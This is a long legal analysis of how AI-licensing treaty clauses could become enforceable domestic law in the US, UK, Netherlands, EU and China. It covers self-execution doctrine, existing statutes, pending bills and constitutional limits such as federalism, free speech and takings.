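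If a court accepted clause B as domestic law, the government might be able to stop an unlicensed training run without a new statute. In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), the government obtained an order limiting how much water Chicago took from Lake Michigan. The Supreme Court said the attorney general needed no statute to bring the case, and relied partly on a treaty with Britain about the waters along the Canadian border. The precedent is imperfect because a federal statute also prohibited the diversion and the defendant was a public body.

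Clause B could also affect private contracts. A data centre that had agreed to supply computing power for an unlicensed run might refuse to perform, arguing that courts should not enforce a contract for an illegal purpose. The developer would then have to argue that the clause was not yet law.

Clause C forbids governments from permitting certain transfers. According to the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement, duties not to act are generally self-executing, which gives some support to treating clause C as self-executing. But a government can refuse permission only if exporters have to ask for it, so the clause depends on a licensing system. The United States already has one for exports, and if it covers model weights, the government could carry out clause C without new legislation from Congress.

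### The United Kingdom and the Netherlands

British courts would not apply any of the clauses without an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this rule strictly in 1989 in litigation over the International Tin Council, which governments had created by treaty to support the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the member governments. The judges held that English courts could not enforce rights that came only from the treaty.

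British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, so if courts applied treaties directly, ministers could change the law without Parliament. When Parliament has passed a statute to carry out a treaty, judges try to read the statute consistently with the treaty, much as American judges do under the Charming Betsy canon.

Dutch courts have much more power to apply treaties than US courts do. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone take effect after publication, and courts must not apply a statute that conflicts with them, even a newer one. The Dutch parliament therefore cannot override such a provision as easily as the US Congress can.

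Dutch judges have applied a treaty provision directly even though it was addressed to governments. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention says that each party "shall adopt and implement" effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. The Netherlands had banned smoking in bars but exempted small ones without employees. An anti-smoking group sued the state, and in 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the provision was precise enough to apply directly and that the exemption conflicted with it.

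A Dutch court might therefore use clause A to strike down an exemption, such as one for start-ups, in an existing licensing law, but it could not create a licensing office if parliament had passed no law. Clause B could apply more directly, though a prosecutor would normally still need a Dutch statute setting a penalty.

Article 93 also covers decisions by international institutions. If an AI treaty let its technical body make binding decisions, a lower training threshold set by that body could take effect in the Netherlands once the government published it. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about methyl bromide would not prevent this.

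### The European Union and China

Agreements that the European Union concludes bind its institutions and member states, and they rank above ordinary EU legislation. A provision has direct effect, meaning private parties can rely on it in court, if it is clear, precise and needs no further measures, and if the nature of the agreement allows it. In *Simutenkov* (2005), a Russian footballer in Spain relied on the EU's partnership agreement with Russia to challenge a Spanish football federation rule limiting how many nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area a team could field. The Court of Justice applied the agreement against the federation, which was not a government body.

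The court was much less willing to apply a treaty in *Intertanko* (2008). Shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution caused by serious negligence. They argued that it was stricter than allowed by the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The court refused to test the directive against either treaty. The EU had not joined MARPOL, and the court found that the Law of the Sea convention, which the EU had joined, balances the interests of states and does not generally give individuals rights.

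An AI treaty that balanced the interests of the United States, China and Europe could meet the same response. A developer probably could not have a strict EU training limit struck down by citing a higher threshold in the treaty. Clause A would also fail the ordinary test for direct effect, because it depends on further measures by each party. Clause B might pass, but officials would still need EU or national legislation to issue licences and fine companies.

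China's constitution does not say whether treaties are domestic law. Chinese courts apply treaties directly in some civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, including the UN convention on the international sale of goods. They treat agreements on public regulation more cautiously. In 2002, the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade cases against the government under Chinese legislation, not directly under World Trade Organization agreements.

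A Chinese company that trained a model in China for domestic customers would usually present no foreign element. Officials would therefore probably need a Chinese law or regulation before they could enforce Clause B. The central government could issue a regulation quickly because it does not have to wait for the national legislature.

### Treaty-following AI

Some AI researchers use "self-executing" in a different sense. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents (systems that can carry out a task with little further guidance) that would follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent would refuse a military official's order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty prohibited the attack.

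The paper calls the arrangement self-executing because the agent's design would prevent the breach without a court order. This has no bearing on whether a treaty is domestic law. An AI agent used by the American government could follow a treaty that American courts would not enforce, just as an official can obey a treaty voluntarily. A developer could also break a treaty that is self-executing in the legal sense if its agents lacked this design.

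*Treaty-Following AI* presents building treaty limits into AI agents as a way to make commitments more credible. Countries are often reluctant to let foreign inspectors watch how they use sensitive systems, and built-in limits could reduce the need for such monitoring. Other governments would still have to verify that every relevant agent had those limits, and the agents would have to interpret treaties reliably, even when their users looked for loopholes. The paper treats both the technical and the legal side as unsolved.

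The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves out those of private companies. A government could use such agents to keep itself from breaching a treaty, for example by having them decline to start an unlicensed training run in a state laboratory. Extending the system to private developers would require the legislature to pass a law that makes them install the limits and forbids them to remove them.

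### The sceptic's third premise

The sceptic's third premise, that a treaty has no domestic force unless a legislature has implemented it, is correct in the United Kingdom and almost certainly correct for clause A in the United States. It is too broad as a general rule, because Percheman won his land under a treaty that Congress had not implemented, and Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions even when they conflict with an Act of the Dutch parliament.

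If a ratified treaty is not self-executing, the legislature must pass a law to give it effect in domestic courts. The treaty still binds the state internationally, and the other parties can demand that it comply. Congress has often passed such laws, including for chemical weapons and substances that damage the ozone layer. A treaty can therefore lead to binding rules for companies without being self-executing.

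Medellín's case supports the sceptic's practical worry that the legislature may do nothing. Mexico had won a ruling from the International Court of Justice that required review for prisoners like him, but no American court would enforce it. Members of Congress introduced bills to provide that review, but none passed. Texas executed him in August 2008, as the Death Penalty Information Center recounts in *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*. In January 2009, the international court found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution.

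Negotiators of an AI treaty could reduce this danger by requiring each state to have a licensing law in force before joining. If Congress refused to pass one, the United States would remain outside the treaty, and the other parties would know before they restricted their own developers that American companies faced no equivalent limit.

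## Existing domestic powers that could carry out an AI agreement

A government that ratifies a treaty does not always need a new statute to carry it out. In 1980, the United States agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into civilian nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed those plants, so it wrote rules requiring their owners to admit the inspectors. A later, stricter inspection agreement did require a new statute, which Congress passed in 2006.

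No American agency licenses AI developers, so a president who wanted to carry out clause A without Congress would have to use statutes written for other purposes. The main candidates are export law, emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and the Atomic Energy Act. Export law does not require a licence to train a model or hold its weights within the United States.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of advanced models before release, which can last up to 30 days. Mondaq notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or permits. A president could replace the order in a day, but would still need authority from a statute to impose such requirements.

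### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, after declaring a national emergency. Presidents use it mainly for sanctions. The president may use "instructions, licenses, or otherwise" to regulate or prohibit the holding, use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. Without that limit, the wording would seem wide enough for clause A.

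No foreigner has an obvious interest in a model that a Texas company trains on its own servers for its own use. But courts have read "interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of people abroad. The government might argue that a developer similarly holds its model for the benefit of foreign shareholders or customers. That would stretch the precedent a long way, since a shareholder owns part of the company, not its weights. The president would also have to explain how a danger created by an American training run comes largely from abroad, perhaps by pointing to foreign spies who might steal the weights.

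On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that a power to regulate does not usually include a power to tax, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly when it wants to.

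That ruling does not prevent a president from requiring licences under the act, which explicitly mentions them. The court's official summary describes the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. A developer selling access abroad fits this description much better than one training a model for its own use.

Three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. They gave weight to the fact that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. An opponent of AI licensing could make the same argument about using the act to license training runs. The three justices also refused to make an exception for emergencies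 or foreign affairs, so they might not accept that courts should read the act generously to keep the United States in compliance with a treaty. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the major questions reasoning did not have the support of a majority of the Court.

The act also exempts "informational materials" under a provision known as the Berman Amendment. This provision bars the president from using the act to restrict imports or exports of books, films and similar works in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

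Harvard Law Review describes Fable 5 and its answers as "arguably" informational materials. Weights are literally information, and a developer can send them as a file. The government could reply that weights work more like a machine than a book, because their main use is to perform tasks. Treasury rules also limit the exemption for informational materials to works that exist at the time of the transaction, which could exclude answers a model has not yet written.

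The exemption covers only imports and exports, so it would not protect a purely domestic training run. But such a run usually involves no foreign property interest, so the emergency powers act would give the president little power over it. Harvard Law Review concluded that the act would have been an even weaker basis than export law for the June 2026 order, although the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

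### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the government could get the goods it needed for defence. Under the act, the president can allocate materials and facilities, collect information about industry, and make companies put defence orders ahead of other work.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. It required companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. In January 2024, the White House said it had used the act to compel reports from developers. Commerce proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

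A president could revive these reports to help carry out clause A, because a regulator cannot license a training run it does not know about. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress had intended the government to survey defence industries, not to supervise commercial software. Even if a court rejected that argument, a developer that filed its report could still go ahead with the run.

The government could use the allocation power to limit training indirectly, by directing advanced chips to military customers first and leaving fewer for private developers. To control the general civilian supply of a material, however, the president must find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the market. A president who wanted to prevent anyone from using the chips for a large training run would struggle to justify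 that finding. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they would be an unreliable basis for a long-term treaty commitment.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act shows what a statute written for clause A might look like. The original 1946 version gave the government a monopoly over fissile material, and a 1954 revision let companies own reactors if they had a licence. A company that possesses plutonium or runs a reactor without the required licence commits an offence, even if nothing crosses a border.

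The act also controls information that private people produce. Its category of "restricted data" covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material, whoever worked it out, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979, the government used the act to get a temporary court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had never had official access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

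If a model could produce detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon, the Energy Department might argue that its weights contained restricted data and that the developer could not freely share them. This argument is untested, and it would not cover a model whose main danger was hacking or biology. It would also depend on what the model had learned, so it could not support a general rule based on training compute.

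Political conditions were also different in 1946. The government had built nearly all of the nuclear industry itself, so Congress took little away from private owners. An equivalent law for AI would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies, which already own the models, chips and data centres.

### State laws on frontier developers

Some American states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must tell the state about risks from models they use only internally. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

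New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for a federal bill groups these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related frontier safety statutes.

These laws cover private conduct inside the country, including some conduct before a model is released, but they do not require developers to get permission. A company that publishes its plan and files its reports can train a model of any size. Schwab and colleagues also cite research that found no duty under California's law to report near misses. If California introduced a licence, a developer might move its training to another state, particularly one with a "right to compute" law that limits regulation of computing. The federal government would still be responsible to other treaty parties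 for what happened there.

The states' authority to regulate AI is in dispute. A December 2025 executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that a president can cancel state laws this way. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026 before a court could rule on challenges from the Justice Department and xAI. At the end of November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

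### Federal bills

Two bills in Congress would give the federal government power over domestic training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish safety plans, undergo annual audits and report risks.

The bill's emergency power comes closest to clause A. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at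 which the government would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer train a model unless the government finds a serious danger. Clause A requires the government's agreement before training starts, so a government that had ratified it would still need to add a licence. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer cite such a risk in a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

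The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its training threshold of 10^26 by regulation but not lower it, so matching a lower limit set by a treaty body would take another act of Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in clause A. During the pause, companies could not train or fine-tune such models, or deploy unreleased ones.

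After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would create most of the licensing system that clause A requires. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, so Congress would restrict American developers before other countries had promised to restrict theirs.

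The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause disputes. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before the bill was introduced, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet that test. The Standard describes the introduced version as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is narrower but still open to interpretation.

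Other bills would regulate later stages. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It has been in committee since September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

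At the start of December 2026, none of these bills had become law. The Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would let states keep AI laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law does. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

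The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They are still four Senate votes short of overcoming a filibuster, and well short of the two thirds in each house needed to override a veto by President Trump. Approving a treaty would also take eleven Republican votes in the Senate.

### The European Union

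The European Union already has more of the necessary law than the United States. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such models in the EU, including American and Chinese ones.

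Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion euros.

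Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will meet the threshold, but it does not need a licence and can train the model without waiting for approval. The duties also depend on placing a model on the market. A European company that trained a very large model purely for research and kept the weights in its laboratory would normally have no duties under these provisions.

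The EU could adapt some parts of its AI Act quickly. The Commission can change the Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' ministers can block. If a treaty body lowered its threshold, the Commission could extend the existing duties to smaller models without amending the Act. Parliament and the ministers would have to amend the Act to require a licence to train or hold those models.

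Researchers disagree about whether European rules will change how companies build models for other markets. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and produce the extra paperwork only for Europe. But they also cite research finding that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so a company that follows the code might apply the measures everywhere. This second argument is stronger for safety training than for reporting, but in both cases Europe would gain no power over a model that its developer never offered there.

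### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and cannot order a company to stop training.

British ministers have some control over who acquires a model. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or put conditions on a deal that gives someone control of sensitive technology, even when both parties are British. The act covers information with commercial value, which should include weights. In 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could also stop one London company from selling weights to another, which clause C would not cover.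 But the act does not apply when a company trains a model and keeps it, because no acquisition occurs.

In an extreme case, the government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations to counter a threat of serious damage to people or national security. Ministers could perhaps use such regulations to halt a particular training run. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, so they could not support a permanent licensing system.

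China controls public access to AI more tightly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because officials examine the service before it launches. They can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

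These reviews focus on a model's outputs. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers are to test their services with at least 2,000 questions, covering subjects such as subversion, discrimination and false information. The 2023 rules also exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model using more than 10^26 operations for internal use without undergoing these reviews.

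Chinese officials can also press a company to stop, even if they cite no specific rule, and few companies would refuse. That might be enough to prevent a training run in China, but other treaty parties would have no published rule or licence register to check China's compliance against.

### Clause A in each jurisdiction

Ratification would leave each government with the following powers over private developers until its legislature or central government made new law.

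| Jurisdiction | What it could enforce now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal government | Probably reports on large training runs; controls on exports of weights; arguably, limits on sharing models that contain nuclear weapon designs | A licence to train a model or hold its weights, and a general power to stop a domestic training run |
| California and New York | Published safety plans and incident reports, in New York from January 2027 | Any licence to train or hold a model |
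| European Union | Evaluation, security and incident reporting for models on its market, with fines and withdrawal | A licence before training, and rules for models that a company keeps to itself |
| United Kingdom | Limits on some sales and licences of weights; short-term emergency regulations | A licence to train a model or hold its weights |
| China | Security assessment and filing before many public launches; suspension of services that break the rules | A published licensing rule for training and for holding weights, including for internal use |

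## Constitutional limits on treaty-based controls over AI models

A legislature that passes a licensing law to carry out clause A must stay within its own constitution. In the United States, a developer could object that the law takes power away from the states, or that it violates the Bill of Rights, the amendments that protect free speech, property and privacy from government interference. A treaty can help the government answer the objection about state power, but it is little or no help against a Bill of Rights objection.

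### *Missouri v. Holland*

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. In the 1910s, two federal courts held that Congress had no power to regulate the hunting of migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds in both countries. Congress passed a statute in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

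In *State of Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a migratory bird treaty and the statute implementing it by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, Congress can carry it out under its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for executing the government's other powers. He found nothing in the Constitution that expressly prohibited the treaty, and he refused to infer a prohibition from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment. Congress could therefore pass a law to implement a treaty even if it might have lacked the power to pass the same law without one.

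Holmes also stressed that the birds were only passing through Missouri and that the United States could protect them only together with another country. This reasoning partly applies to AI. A data centre in Texas does not move across borders, but a model trained there can affect people everywhere, and one country's limit on training does little if its rivals have none.

### *Bond v. United States*

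Many lawyers expected the Supreme Court to narrow *Holland* in 2014, when it decided a chemical weapons case. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, she repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, car door handles and front doorknob. The woman's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

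All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, noted that the statute defined a toxic chemical broadly enough to cover common household substances. Because states normally prosecute local assaults, he required a "clear indication" that Congress had meant the statute to cover them, and found none. The majority did not reconsider *Holland*.

The other three justices thought the statute plainly covered Bond and would have limited the treaty power instead. Justice Scalia argued that the power to make treaties does not include the power to implement them, so Congress must rely on another power listed in the Constitution. Justice Thomas argued that treaties can arrange dealings with other nations but cannot regulate purely domestic affairs. Justice Alito would have limited treaties to matters of "legitimate international concern". According to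 SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, Alito joined only the first part of Scalia's opinion, so only Scalia and Thomas rejected Holmes's statement about implementing statutes.

*Holland* still binds lower courts, though Mulligan cites a federal appeals court that wrote in 2022 that the decision "might rest on shaky ground".

### Why the commerce power matters more for AI

Congress probably does not need *Holland* to license AI developers, because it can regulate interstate commerce. Dodge (2014) points out in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* that the prosecutors in Bond's case had given up their Commerce Clause argument. The government would be unlikely to repeat that mistake in a case about AI.

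In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing as a whole affects a national market. The case for regulating large training runs is stronger, because developers buy chips and electricity on a huge scale and usually sell their models across the country. Someone who keeps a free copy of the weights for private use is more like the home grower, whom Congress could regulate under *Raich*.

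A licensing statute could therefore survive even if the Supreme Court adopted Scalia's view, since the commerce power is one of Congress's enumerated powers. If the court adopted Thomas's view, it might hold that clause A was not a proper subject for a treaty, but Congress could still require the same licence by ordinary legislation. The commerce power would also support a congressional-executive agreement. Some scholars think *Holland* does not apply to such agreements.

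*Bond* would still affect how Congress wrote the statute. If Congress made it a crime to possess a "dangerous AI model" without defining the term, a court might refuse to apply the law to a teenager who used a downloaded model to harass a classmate. Defining the term by a threshold of 10^26 operations would reduce the doubt about what the law covers. Congress should also say expressly whether an individual with a downloaded copy needs a licence.

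Congress could not make the states run the licensing system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to carry out background checks on handgun buyers. The court has not decided whether a treaty would change that rule, so having a federal agency run the system would be safer.

### State right-to-compute laws

Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025, basing the right on the property and free-expression guarantees in the state constitution. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) requires restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The legislature's *Definitions* (2025) limits such interests to those "of the highest order" in protecting the public that no less restrictive measure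 could serve.

Under the Supremacy Clause, a federal licensing statute would prevail over both this Montana law and the state constitution. A Montana company that trained a model without the federal licence could not use the state law as a defence, and would struggle to claim that it was using its computers for a "lawful purpose". The government could bring its case in federal court. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the First Congress created lower federal courts in 1789 partly because it feared that state courts would not enforce treaties against their own legislatures.

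If the United States ratified clause A but Congress passed no implementing statute, Montana's law would remain in force, as the Texas rule did in *Medellín*. State officials who tried to license developers on their own initiative would then have to meet Montana's demanding test.

### Treaties and the Bill of Rights

Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at a base in England. Under an agreement between the United States and Britain, an American military court tried her without a civilian jury. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the military could not try civilian family members this way for capital crimes in peacetime. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from constitutional limits. He distinguished *Holland* because the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific constitutional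 guarantee.

A majority of the court adopted Black's principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A law in Washington, D.C., banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they would bring the embassy's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The government defended the law partly by citing its international duty to protect the dignity of embassies. The court struck down the ban on signs because it restricted political speech based on its content, and a narrower federal law already protected diplomats from intimidation and harassment. It upheld another part of the law, which let police disperse crowds, because a lower court had limited it to gatherings that threatened an embassy's security or peace.

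The court added that recognition in international law does not automatically make an interest "compelling". The United States therefore could not defend an AI licensing law just by pointing to a treaty. It would have to present evidence of the danger and explain why the licence was a suitable response.

### Encryption and the speech status of weights

The amount of evidence the government would need depends on whether the law restricts speech. If the law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. If it burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that does not affect speech generally needs only a rational basis.

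The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption software. An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, describes how the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and the court never issued a new decision.

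Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said intermediate scrutiny should apply, since code also makes a computer do something.

The main reason to doubt that *Bernstein* and *Junger* protect weights is that source code is written for people to read, whereas nobody can read a model's billions of weights and follow an argument. Defenders of open publication can reply that researchers also communicate something when they share weights for others to study and improve.

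*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less famous but more useful to the government. The case arose under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, partly to carry out two copyright treaties. The act restricts the distribution of tools that break digital locks. An appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A statute that implemented a treaty thus survived a First Amendment challenge to its limits on publishing software within the United States.

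### The debate about model outputs

Scholars also disagree about whether a model's outputs are speech. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that they are not the user's speech, nor the developer's, since developers do not endorse or even foresee most of them. On this view, the First Amendment still partly protects AI as a tool that helps people speak, but less than it protects speech itself. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that outputs are speech and that treating them otherwise would let the government decide what an AI system may tell people.

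Commentators are similarly divided over whether AI models are speech. One article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain, so restrictions should face strict scrutiny. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that general AI systems are tools, which people can use for expression or for tasks such as designing proteins. It accepts that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

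The argument that models are tools seems stronger for clause A, because the clause does not depend on what a model outputs and would apply equally to a chatbot and a very large weather model. Courts have not settled the matter. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Training, possession and publication

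A limit on training is the easiest part of clause A to defend because it regulates computing above a set amount, whatever the model's subject. A developer could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press, while a compute threshold would cover every kind of model. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

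The government has done well under that standard when national security is at stake. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and gave weight to the government's fear that China would collect data on Americans.

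A ban on possessing model weights is harder to defend if courts treat weights like books. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, but said governments could still prohibit possession of things such as drugs and guns. A court that considered weights a tool would probably treat them like drugs and guns. The government would still have to explain what it gained by punishing someone for possessing weights that millions of others could download.

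Clause A does not mention publication, but a government would probably forbid it in most licences, and that restriction carries the greatest constitutional risk. A court might follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny because the danger lies in what the model can do. If officials instead argued that readers might learn dangerous facts from the model's answers, the restriction would look much more like censorship of content. A restriction can still survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups.

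Export regulators have mostly avoided this dispute by excluding published software from their controls. Harvard Law Review describes that exclusion as reflecting First Amendment values of free access to information. A statute requiring permission before first publication would remove the exclusion, and courts would have to resolve the dispute.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Older cases suggest what those protections could be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because it did not ensure a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Courts have also rejected permit systems that let officials refuse for any reason they like. An AI licensing law with published criteria,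 a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would be much safer from a constitutional challenge than one that left everything to an official's judgment. Clause A does not require these protections or prevent a country from adding them.

### Compensation for developers

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The rule is strictest when officials physically take something. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it required them to hand over. The government would probably also owe compensation if it seized a developer's servers or took a copy of its weights for government use.

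A rule that only limits what owners may do with their property is usually not a taking. Courts consider how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders owned old artefacts made with the feathers of eagles and other protected birds. Federal law, including the statute at issue in *Holland*, prohibited them from selling the artefacts. The Supreme Court found no taking, even though the traders had lost the most profitable use of their property, because they could still keep the artefacts or give them away.

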